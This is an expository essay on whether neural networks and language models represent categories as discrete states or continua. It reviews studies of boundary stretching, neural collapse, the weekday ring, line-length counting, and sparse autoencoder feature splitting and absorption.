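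In *Categorical Perception*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021) ran a similar experiment on neural networks. They made a series of images in which a handwritten 4 gradually becomes a 9, and measured the distance between neighbouring images in activation space. Before training, the distances were roughly even along the series. After training, they were largest at the decision boundary between 4 and 9, which means that training had stretched the space there.

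A second experiment used a network that had learned to tell cats from dogs. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal made a loop of images that ran from a dog to a cat, to another cat, to another dog and back to the first dog. In the last hidden layer, neighbouring images were far apart only when they fell on opposite sides of the line between cats and dogs. The cat-to-cat and dog-to-dog changes served as a control, showing that this separation wasn't simply a reaction to any large change in appearance. Early layers did react to such changes, for example when a tongue appeared, but later layers responded little to it.

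### Why a boundary stretches

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explain the stretching as a response to noise. They assume that activations vary a little at random, as they do in brains and in networks whose designers add noise during training. This noise can change the label of an input near a category boundary, but not of one far inside the category, where a slightly distorted 4 is still classified as a 4. A network therefore makes fewer mistakes if it spreads out the inputs near the boundary, because the noise is then less likely to change their labels.

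The mathematical version compares two kinds of sensitivity at each point x along a series of inputs. Category sensitivity, F_cat(x), measures how quickly the probability of belonging to a category changes as x changes. Neural sensitivity, F_code(x), measures how much the activations change, relative to their noise. Both are examples of what statisticians call Fisher information. In a network with many units and little noise, the information about the category that the noise destroys is approximately

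½ × the average of F_cat(x) / F_code(x)

over all the inputs. To keep this small, the network needs high neural sensitivity wherever category sensitivity is high.

To see where that is, let x be the position of an image between 4 and 9, with the boundary at x = 0, and let the probability that the image is a 9 be

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−kx))

where k sets how abruptly 4s give way to 9s. The slope of this curve is k·p·(1 − p). With two categories, category sensitivity is the slope squared divided by p(1 − p), so

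F_cat(x) = k²·p·(1 − p)

If k = 4, category sensitivity at the boundary, where p is 0.5, is 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4. One unit away, where p is about 0.982, it is 16 × 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.28. Sensitivity is therefore about fourteen times higher at the boundary.

Suppose inputs occur equally often at those two places and the network has a total neural sensitivity of 10 to divide between them. If it gives 5 to each, the two ratios add up to 4/5 + 0.28/5, or about 0.86. If it gives 8 to the boundary and 2 to the inside of the category, they add up to 4/8 + 0.28/2 = 0.64, so the network loses less information. Too much stretching at the boundary increases the loss again. A split of 9.5 and 0.5 gives 0.98, because the inside of the category then has too little sensitivity.

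In a later paper, *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025), Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal extended the theory to networks with many layers and to more than two categories. They found that category sensitivity doesn't always peak exactly at the boundary. If the 9s vary more than the 4s, for example, the peak moves towards the 9s, usually only slightly. They also calculated neural sensitivity directly for a digit classifier, and it was highest around the boundary between 4 and 9, as the theory predicts.

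The derivation relies on restrictive assumptions, including that the network learns from the full distribution of possible inputs rather than a limited sample, but the experiments suggest that the result holds more widely. The result concerns how far apart a network places its inputs, so it doesn't establish whether activation space also has stable regions, where small changes hardly affect later layers. Although learning a category should stretch the space at the category's boundary, finding stretched space doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned a category.

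### Numbers with one digit and two

A similar problem arises in research on language models. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) tested six models, all small by current standards, on sentences containing numbers from 4 to 20. Language models tend to space numbers by ratio, so that 4 and 8 are about as far apart as 8 and 16. Cacioli compared two formulas for the distance between the activations for two numbers. The first used only the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The second also added a fixed amount when one number had one digit and the other had two.

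The formula with the extra amount fitted better in all six models, at every layer in the main analysis. The effect was several times stronger at 100, where numbers gain a third digit. When Cacioli moved the supposed boundary to 15, where the number of digits doesn't change, the extra amount made the fit worse. It also made the fit worse for temperatures, with 22°C as the assumed boundary between cold and hot.

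Some models that showed the stretching could not report the distinction. Cacioli asked them to choose between descriptions such as "one digit" and "two digits". Google's Gemma switched its answer at exactly 10, and Alibaba's Qwen switched one or two numbers late. Llama, Mistral and Phi never switched reliably. (The sixth model, a version of Llama without training in following instructions, could not take this test properly.)

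Two-digit numbers form a category with a sharp boundary, but nobody trained these models to sort numbers by length. The stretching may be a by-product of how people write numbers. Most of the models read "9" as one token (the unit in which a language model takes in text) and "10" as two, so the format of the input changes abruptly at that point. Cacioli concludes that such changes are enough to produce the stretching, without any knowledge of the category.

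Llama complicates this explanation. It reads "9" and "10" as one token each, yet its activation space is also stretched between them. Cacioli infers that the change in the number of characters must be enough to cause the stretching. But Llama receives each number as a single vocabulary entry, so its input doesn't show that "10" has more characters than "9". It must have learned the difference from how one-digit and two-digit numbers occur in text, perhaps because many writers spell out numbers below ten. This is still learning, even if it has more to do with writing habits than with quantity.

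The difference also has some effect on what the models do. When asked which of two numbers was larger, five of the six models were more confident about pairs on opposite sides of 10 than about equally spaced pairs on the same side. In Llama, Cacioli pushed the activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. Pushing in early layers changed the model's confidence a good deal, but pushing in the middle layers, where the stretching was more pronounced, hardly changed it.

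Neither negative result is strong. Mistral mostly picked the same answer position whatever the question, so it may have failed at the multiple-choice format rather than at counting digits. The line between hot and cold is vague and depends on what is measured, since 22°C is warm for a bedroom and cold for a bath. Categories with a clearer boundary, such as singular and plural, would be a fairer test of whether meaning alone can stretch the space.

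On this evidence, "by-product" seems the better description, at least for the models that cannot report the distinction. Spelled-out numbers would be a useful check, because a model that had the category could apply it to "nine" and "ten", where the spelling doesn't show that ten has one more digit than nine.

### Neural collapse

Engineers often keep training an image classifier after it labels all its training pictures correctly, because the cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this late phase in three types of network and seven image datasets in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They found that the last-layer activations for all the training pictures in a class converge on the class average. The class averages also move until every pair is equally far apart, so three classes form an equilateral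 triangle. Eventually, the network in effect chooses the class with the nearest average. They named this neural collapse.

A simple prototype model also chooses the category with the nearest average. But a fully collapsed network would lose the differences in typicality that led psychologists to propose prototypes, because the training pictures of penguins would lie exactly as close to the bird average as the pictures of robins. It would also lose the similarities between categories. Zhao and colleagues point out that cars would be as far from trucks as from dogs.

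The collapse may be weak evidence of how the network handles pictures it hasn't seen. Papyan and colleagues reported that accuracy on new pictures improved during the late phase. However, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a standard classifier that collapsed on its training pictures but not on new ones, and several settings in which more collapse in training went with worse performance afterwards.

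### Broad classes first

If the theory applies to language models, they should collapse too. A long passage of text almost never occurs twice, so in training each passage comes with only one next word. Zhao and colleagues note that the theory therefore predicts that a model will represent all passages with different next words as equally far apart, regardless of meaning. They tested this on small models and artificial languages. In one language, an input might contain the tokens for "dark red" and "small circle", and the right answer was the single label "red circle". Each label was a separate output, with nothing to show that "red circle" had more in common with "red square" than with "blue star".

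Early in training, the models nevertheless placed inputs that shared a colour or a shape closer together, without being given labels for either. With more training, these categories largely disappeared from the final layer, and the models, especially the larger ones, moved towards the equal spacing that the theory predicts.

Full-sized language models don't go that far. Abrahao measured how the activations of 14 models varied. In all but one, 79% to 91% of the variation was among passages with the same next word. That share would be zero after a complete collapse. Differences between the ten broad groups of words accounted for only 4% to 12%. Abrahao argues that models have to keep the variation because the choice between similar words depends on context. A model that retained only "some breakable object" after "Mary broke the" could not use the rest of the passage to choose between a vase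 and a window.

The broad groups did appear early, as in the artificial languages. In the Pythia family of models, the groups' share of the variation rose sharply within the first 64 training steps, peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand, and then fell to between 5% and 7%. It later partly recovered in four of the six model sizes, which did not happen in the artificial languages.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found a similar order in what a model predicts. They tested whether a language model first learns how individual words are used and then groups them, as an exemplar account would suggest, or starts with the groups. They used saved versions of GPT-2 small, an early language model, from 450 points in its training. One group of verbs included "give" and "sell", which people often follow with "to the" and a recipient. Another included "go" and "walk",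 where "to the" usually introduces a place. At each point, they compared the model's next-word predictions after the different verbs.

The model's predictions for the two groups diverged 50 training steps before its predictions for verbs within a group did. In a second comparison, between verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", differences between the groups and within them appeared at the same time. Jian and Manning also built a simple exemplar learner, which just counted the words that occurred near each verb. In that learner, by contrast, verbs like "give" first became less alike, and became more alike only after it had processed more text.

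Fifty steps is a short lead in a training run of 400,000, and half the comparisons showed no lead. The results are better evidence against word-by-word learning than for a distinct early stage of pure abstraction. The exemplar learner was also very basic, and one that took account of similarity, as exemplar models in psychology do, might treat related verbs alike early on. The study covers one model design and one language, and it examines only the model's predictions, not its internal states.

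## Are the categories inside a network discrete?

The activations in a layer can vary continuously. There is always a point halfway between the points for "Monday" and "Tuesday" in a language model's activation space, so it isn't obvious what a separate internal state for Monday could be.

Computer memory raises the same puzzle. The voltage in a memory circuit varies continuously, but the circuits that read it treat any low voltage as a 0 and any high voltage as a 1. A little electrical noise doesn't change the reading, and the voltage passes through the middle range only while it switches. The 0 and the 1 are separate states because of how the rest of the machine responds to the voltage.

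### A test for separate states

A network's activations could form separate states in the same way. The test has three parts:

1. Small changes within a state make little difference to what the network does next.
2. Changes of the same size across the state's edge make a large difference.
3. Ordinary inputs rarely produce activations in between.

Researchers have to apply the first two parts to later activations or output probabilities, because a classifier's final label always switches abruptly and would pass too easily. The third part isn't enough on its own. A model that reads only seven day names may produce only seven groups of activations, but its later layers might still treat a point between two groups as a valid time between two days.

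Anyone can calculate the midpoint of two activations, even for ideas as unrelated as love and the logician Kurt Gödel. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) proposes that such a point matters in a model only if it meets some further condition, such as lying in a stable region, playing a part in later computation or changing the output systematically. A midpoint that met such a condition might be a state that people have no word for.

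### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for stable regions in small language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They took pairs of texts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". After the first layer, they recorded the last word's activations in each text, A and B. They then ran the first text again with A replaced by a mixture,

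A + α·(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the last layer's activations moved.

For pairs like this one, the last layer hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that dissimilar texts lie in different stable regions and similar texts share one. The jumps are good evidence for the first claim, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Networks with random weights also changed at a nearly steady rate, so a steady rate can mean that there are no regions at all.

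In 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, the jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened with training. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Google's Gemma. The regions seem to follow what the model predicts next, since different words tend to come after "very" than after "in". That makes them states in the sense of the test, but not necessarily categories that a person would recognise.

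The jumps build up over many layers. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found in GPT-2 Large that the flat parts became flatter and the jumps steeper as they increased the number of layers between the change and the measurement. A toy calculation shows how four layers, each with a gradual effect, can together produce something close to a step. Suppose a point lies a fraction x of the way from A to B, and each layer moves it to 3x² − 2x³. A point at 0.3 moves to 0.22, then to 0.12, 0.04 and 0.005, while a point at 0.7 moves to 0.78, 0.88, 0.96 and 0.995.

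A flat area around an activation may also be a sign that the network would ordinarily produce it. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found flat areas around real activations but not around artificial ones built from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Researchers have since used this sign to examine how networks represent the days of the week.

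### The ring of weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days in a circle, in calendar order. On a perfectly even circle, neighbouring days would be 360/7, or about 51, degrees apart. If the days are numbered from 0, day n has the coordinates

(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

A circle suits the calendar, because adding two days is a turn of about 103 degrees and Monday follows Sunday without a special rule.

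Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral completed 31 of 49 prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B completed 29. The researchers then changed the model's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the layer's activations to their average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. The models therefore use the circle's information about the day.

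It was less clear whether the parts of the circle between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues noted that the days formed seven clusters with nothing between them. But when they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late one closer to Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

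A later experiment seemed to support them. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations for each answer at layer 28 of 32. They drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, then replaced the model's activations with points along the curve and let the calculation continue. As they moved along the curve, the model's probabilities shifted smoothly from one day to the next. When they used points on a straight line across the curve instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

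However, the researchers fitted the curve between the averages themselves. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes "seven clusters" of outputs and a path fitted through them in *manifold steering*, an account of the same work. A circle also doesn't require a continuous quantity. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them, and prove that this kind of symmetry shapes the geometry. Twelve separate words can therefore form a circle with nothing between them.

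*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B works out six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 in base 10 and then converts 14 into February. Llama may therefore not do calendar arithmetic by turning around the circle. This is compatible with the result of Engels and colleagues, because a model can read the starting day or month from a circle and do the sum elsewhere.

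### Seven spokes

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the arcs directly. Like Wurgaft and colleagues, they drew a ring through the seven averages, but they used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 2. As they moved around the ring at constant speed, the model's later activations and output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, so a graph of the response looks like a staircase.

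They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters layer 28, for points on the ring, inside it and outside it. They found seven areas of low sensitivity, each centred on a day and extending inwards and outwards like a spoke. For changes along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between the days as at them, compared with 6.7 times for Mistral 7B and 1.3 times for the older GPT-2 XL. When the researchers counted changes in every direction, sensitivity was only 12% higher between the days in Llama, 30% in Mistral and 1% in GPT-2 XL. The boundaries between the days are therefore sharp mainly for movement from one day towards the next, and GPT-2 XL hardly has them.

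The steps might have come from the model's vocabulary, which has a separate entry for each day's name. To check, Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday entries (each name with and without a space in front) from the output. The overall signal shrank substantially, but the seven peaks remained, so the names amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it. The words whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely weren't weekday names and were no more closely related to them than random words were.

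If the arcs between days represent anything, it is most plausibly time of day. On a ring that represented time continuously, a full day would take up about 51 degrees, so midnight should lie about 26 degrees from noon. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" for 22 different hours. The hour shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lay 44 to 60 degrees apart. The shifts went in the expected directions, as Engels and colleagues had found, but phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size.

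The model represents the hour, but almost entirely outside the plane of the ring. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the researchers steered the day up to halfway towards its neighbour, and the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size along the direction that separates late from early, with the part along the ring removed, changed it by one to two hours. This is strong evidence that the ring does not work as a clock.

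Gupta and colleagues tested the other candidate, doubt between two days, with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how strongly each sentence favoured either day. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved 21% to 27% of the way to the centre along one day's spoke, rather than around the ring towards the other day.

This result is less surprising than it looks for days further apart. Tuesday is halfway round the ring from Monday to Wednesday, so the ring could hardly represent doubt between Monday and Wednesday without also representing Tuesday. Neighbouring days are a fairer test, but the evidence for them is weaker, because in five further sets of sentences with different wording their clusters were too close together to separate cleanly.

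### Weekdays in ordinary text

The third part of the test concerns ordinary inputs, so Gupta and colleagues used tens of thousands of short excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. The days seemed at first to fail this part, because their clouds of activations overlapped. Activations for the same day were scattered by about 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart.

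The researchers then replaced the day at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven results. This removed any effect the preceding words had on all seven days alike. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared. Context had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it. A state for Monday is therefore a position relative to where the other days would be in the same sentence, rather than a fixed spot in activation space.

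Other concepts may be less orderly. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put about 1,000 words into different contexts, such as a prompt to think about a thing's sensory properties or about a typical situation involving it. The words' representations moved in different directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation, so subtracting one shared shift would not sort a varied vocabulary into neat clusters as it does the days.

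One could instead describe activation space as a set of regions, with continuous variation inside each. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes two models this way. Some regions were narrow and covered a specific set of words, while others covered a broad theme. But in this method, as in k-means, the researchers choose the number of regions. The method is useful for description, but it can't show that the regions have edges.

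### Why late layers look smooth

Gupta and colleagues also steered at layer 28, close to the output, and there the response was much smoother. Few layers remain after that to turn a gradual change into a step. This probably explains why Wurgaft and colleagues saw a continuous ring. When Gupta and colleagues used the earlier study's questions but steered the day's name at layer 2, the steps returned.

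The two groups' measurements therefore agree, but the groups disagree about what a smooth response near the output means. It seems to be weak evidence about whether the categories are discrete, because the last stage of the calculation turns activations into probabilities smoothly, whatever the activations represent. Even mixing the activations for two unrelated answers just before the output could shift probability gradually from one answer to the other.

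Seven separate states is the better reading of the weekdays in Llama, with some reservations. Gupta and colleagues found the clearest steps at layer 2 but examined ordinary text at layer 28, so they haven't shown that the days pass all three parts of the test at one layer. The gaps probably exist at layer 2 as well, since the day was easy to read off from the earliest layers. They also caution that nobody yet knows how reliably low sensitivity marks the activations a network ordinarily produces. Weekdays are also an easy case for separate states, because there are only seven.

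### Counting the characters in a line

Continuous structure matters more when a model has to predict line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width, as old emails and scanned documents often are. The model has no image of the page, and its tokens don't come labelled with their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. In one example, a line can hold 50 characters and already has 42. Including the space before it, "aluminum" needs nine more characters, while "tin" needs four. The model correctly starts a new line before "aluminum" but not before "tin".

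The researchers averaged the model's activations for every count from 1 to 150. The averages lay in order along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. When they erased those dimensions, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks and hardly worse at anything else. When they replaced the average for the true count with the average for another count, the model's decision about "aluminum" changed to match the new count.

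The model then compares the count with the width of the line, which it represents on a second curve. The comparison takes place in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Some of these heads rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is strongest when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a good estimate of the characters remaining, r. Late in the network, the model represents r and the length of the next word, w, along directions roughly at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't:

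r − w ≥ 0

With eight characters left, "tin" gives 8 − 4 = 4 and fits, while "aluminum" gives 8 − 9 = −1 and doesn't.

A few separate states such as "early in the line" and "nearly full" would not be enough for this, because a difference of one character can decide whether a word fits. Character counts are whole numbers, just as days are separate days, yet the model doesn't seem to keep a separate state for each. When the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the count from the activations after an early layer, the typical error was about five characters, so 42 and 43 must overlap heavily. The number of values a quantity can take therefore doesn't settle how a network represents it. (Gurnee and colleagues didn't measure sensitivity between neighbouring counts, so small steps along the curve remain possible.)

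The same model can also look discrete when studied with a different tool. Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary method related to the sparse autoencoder and found ten features for the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two were active at once, and their relative strengths showed where the count fell between them. The researchers treat the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of one thing, so a list of features doesn't prove that the model has separate states.

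*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* covers four other tasks involving ordered quantities, including the depth of nested brackets and the size of numbers, in three small models. Similar curves appeared where the model could compute the quantity from the identity of nearby tokens. Where it had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

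Images give clearer examples of genuine intermediate values. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) tested vision-language models on a series of pictures that changed gradually from yellow through orange to red, and on another in which a standing man leaned over until he was lying down. The models' internal representations also moved gradually from one end to the other. Training a model to connect pictures with words might instead have forced the pictures into separate groups. Wurgaft and colleagues found a continuous curve in a small network that predicts video of a car in a valley. Steering the network along the curve made the car move smoothly uphill, while steering it in a straight line produced blurred pictures.

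In these cases, the points between two familiar examples also represent something, such as the color orange or a car halfway up a slope. So a category like "red" may be part of a continuum, with no boundary until a later layer maps points to words.

### Hate speech and other tweets

People also disagree about where some categories end, so a network might have no clear division to learn for them. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) compared one such category, the South Asian decorative art rangoli, with clearer ones. They began with two image classifiers. Pictures of cats, dogs and cars formed coherent groups in both, with cats closer to dogs than to cars. Pictures of rangoli, for which the classifiers had no label, varied much more.

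They then gave two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and the older BERT-large, 100 sentences from each of several classes. For each sentence, they averaged the final layer's activations over all tokens. Their separation ratio is the typical distance between sentences from different classes divided by the typical distance between sentences from the same class, so a ratio of 1 means no separation.

| Classes | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
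|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hate speech and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Both models separated the academic topics clearly but barely separated the tweets. Ponde and colleagues suggest that models separate categories less well as the distinction becomes less clear to people. The results for the academic pairs only partly support this, because BERT separated the two branches of computer science slightly better than it separated computer science from Shakespeare.

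The researchers also asked whether the two groups of tweets were spread out differently, even if their centres coincided. The difference was marginal in GPT-OSS, and in BERT it was no larger than chance might produce. Adding an instruction before each tweet to classify the text as hate speech or not didn't help.

But two classes can be sharply divided even when the ratio is near 1. GPT-OSS has 2,880 activations in its final layer. Suppose that each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that hateful tweets differ from the others on only one of them, by 4 on average. The average squared distance between two tweets is then 2 × 2,880 = 5,760 within a class and 5,760 + 16 = 5,776 between classes. After taking square roots, the ratio of the distances is about 1.001, lower than the one Ponde and colleagues found. Yet a threshold on that one activation, midway between the two class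 averages, would sort about 98% of the tweets correctly.

Averaging over tokens can hide a division too. If a single word makes a tweet hateful, the average dilutes its effect. A model also needs the relevant information at the point where it is about to give a verdict, and the average gives that point no extra weight. Earlier layers might separate the tweets better than the final one, which is mainly used to predict words. Ponde and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed structure in earlier layers and that poor separation doesn't make classification impossible.

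A hundred sentences per class are enough to reveal a difference as large as the one between academic topics, but too few to search 2,880 dimensions for a subtle one. With 200 points in that many dimensions, some flat boundary will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random.

The sentences also favoured the academic topics. Many of the academic sentences contain the technical terms of their subject, and one begins with "Information security". All the tweets came from the 2020 American presidential election. The researchers chose them that way so that subject and style wouldn't reveal the label, but they didn't control the academic sentences in this way. The comparison may therefore reflect vocabulary more than how clear a concept is. The labels are also doubtful, since one tweet labelled hateful reads "Worship of dictator trump", which many people would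 call rude but not hateful.

The results do support the claim that hatefulness isn't among the main things that determine where these two models place a tweet in their final layer. To test whether either model has a separate state for hatefulness, researchers would need to find a candidate direction using some tweets and check it on others. They could then steer the model along that direction from an early layer and see whether its response changes gradually or jumps.

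## Can the concepts in a network be counted and listed?

To test a network for hatefulness, researchers start with a category that people have already named. Many would also like to list everything a network represents without choosing the categories first. A complete list would be possible only if the network has a definite set of concepts. Otherwise, the list would depend on the method that produced it.

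### More features than units

Counting units doesn't give the answer, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case in which two features share one unit. Let a be 1 when the first feature is present and 0 when it isn't, let b do the same for the second, and let the unit hold

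h = a − b

A later layer can recover a by replacing negative values of h with zero, and b by doing the same to −h. This fails only when both features are present, because h is then 0, as it is when neither is present. If each feature independently occurs in one input in 100, both occur in only one input in 10,000.

Most features of text are rare. Few sentences mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and fewer still mention both the bridge and rugby. A layer with a few thousand units could therefore represent far more features than that. (A mixed unit isn't proof of superposition, though. Two features at right angles will also both show up in the same unit if their directions don't line up with the units.)

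### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list

If only a few features are present at a time, each activation should be the sum of a few feature directions. A sparse autoencoder searches for a set of directions that makes this work. Its encoder turns the layer's activations, x, into a long list of numbers, z, with one number for each entry in a dictionary:

z = ReLU(W·x + b)

Here W and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The dictionary stores a direction, d, for each entry. Adding up these directions in proportion to z, plus a learned constant c, gives an approximation of the original activations:

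x̂ = z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimize

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × penalty

The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty grows with the number or strength of the active entries, and λ sets its weight. Some versions instead limit how many entries can be active, for example to an average of 40 per token.

Researchers then read the passages that activate an entry most strongly and name it, for example "punctuation". This step can mislead them. Shi and colleagues describe a study of the language model BERT in which people looked for patterns in sets of sentences. They found patterns in 80% of the sets that scored highest on the model's own units, 82% of the sets that scored highest along random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. An entry's apparent meaning is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

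Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary before training, so we can't use the number of entries to count the network's concepts. They might still hope that a large enough dictionary would contain all the right entries.

### How "punctuation" can disappear

Larger dictionaries have their own problem, which is that general entries can disappear or develop gaps. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with punctuation in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. A small dictionary might have one entry for all punctuation marks. A larger one might replace it with separate entries for commas, full stops and question marks, which is called feature splitting. Or it might keep the general entry but have it no longer activate at commas, because a separate comma entry activates there instead, which is called feature absorption.

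A small example shows why training rewards both. Suppose a text contains 60 commas, 30 full stops and 10 question marks, and the network represents each mark as the sum of a general punctuation direction and a direction for that mark. A dictionary with one entry for each of these four directions uses two entries at every mark, for 200 uses in all. A split dictionary has three entries: "punctuation plus comma", "punctuation plus full stop" and "punctuation plus question mark". It reconstructs the same activations with one entry at every mark, for 100 uses in all, and leaves the fourth entry free for something else.

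For absorption, suppose the dictionary has a general entry and a comma entry, but no separate entries for the other marks. If the general entry is active at every mark, the total is 100 + 60 = 160. If the comma entry's direction already includes the punctuation direction, the general entry can be inactive at commas, and the total falls to 40 + 60 = 100. The reconstruction is equally good in both cases.

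Some penalties add up the strengths of the active entries instead of counting them. Combining two entries into one still lowers such a penalty, but by less. Two perpendicular directions of length 1 give a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 as separate entries, while a single entry pointing along their sum gives √2, or about 1.41. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a pair of entries that both kinds of penalty favour splitting and absorption when the reconstruction is equally accurate.

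In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) produced absorption in artificial data whose true features they knew. The data contained four features at right angles to one another, and the sparse autoencoder had four entries. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the entry for the broader feature was inactive whenever the narrower one was present.

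The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 2B. One entry was active for most tokens beginning with S but not for "short", which had its own active entry. Removing the "short" entry made the model much less likely to give S as the word's first letter. But if the researchers first took out the part of the entry that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, removing the rest had little effect. The model was still using the general "starts with S" feature, even though the entry for it was inactive.

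Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 35%. They caution that the measure depends on hand-picked thresholds, has no estimate of false positives and covers only the first letters of words.

Splitting can also occur when there is nothing more specific to find. Shi and colleagues describe another case in which the data came from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two entries.

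### A test for a definitive list

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They compared eight sparse autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 entries each, for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

One test for completeness was to add entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Entries unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, which showed that it was incomplete. One dictionary of 1,536 entries had 657 with no close match in a dictionary half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure". Entries that did have a close match tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice.

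To test whether entries were atomic, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of the dictionaries. It had 2,304 entries and used about four of them for each direction. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. These decompositions accounted for 55% of the variation among the directions. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time.

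Leask and colleagues attribute such composite entries to sparsity. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six entries can cover them, with two active for a blue square. With nine entries, one for each coloured shape, only one is active at a time. This is sparser, so a large dictionary tends to have an entry for "blue square" instead of one for "blue" and one for "square".

The results show that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, but not that every larger one would be. The evidence on atomicity is weaker. As Shi and colleagues point out, the second autoencoder only reconstructs the dictionary's directions, and the experiment didn't test whether GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. The second autoencoder also favours sparse descriptions, so there is no more reason to consider its entries basic than those of the original dictionary.

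With the dictionary size fixed, the method came fairly close to producing a unique list. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 entries from different random starting points, and 94% of the entries in one had a close match in the other. Shi and colleagues describe later work on the entries that don't recur. Most of these respond to rare surface details and contribute little, but together they cover much the same part of activation space in each training run. This may be like describing a flat field with axes running north and east or with axes running northeast and northwest, since both pairs cover the same field and neither is the correct one.

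### Repairs

Bussmann and colleagues reduced absorption by nesting dictionaries inside one another. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 entries had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. An entry for "punctuation except commas" would do badly in the smallest dictionary, which may have no separate entry for commas. With 40 entries active on average, nesting cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05, but the reconstruction explained 70% of the variation in the activations instead of 72%.

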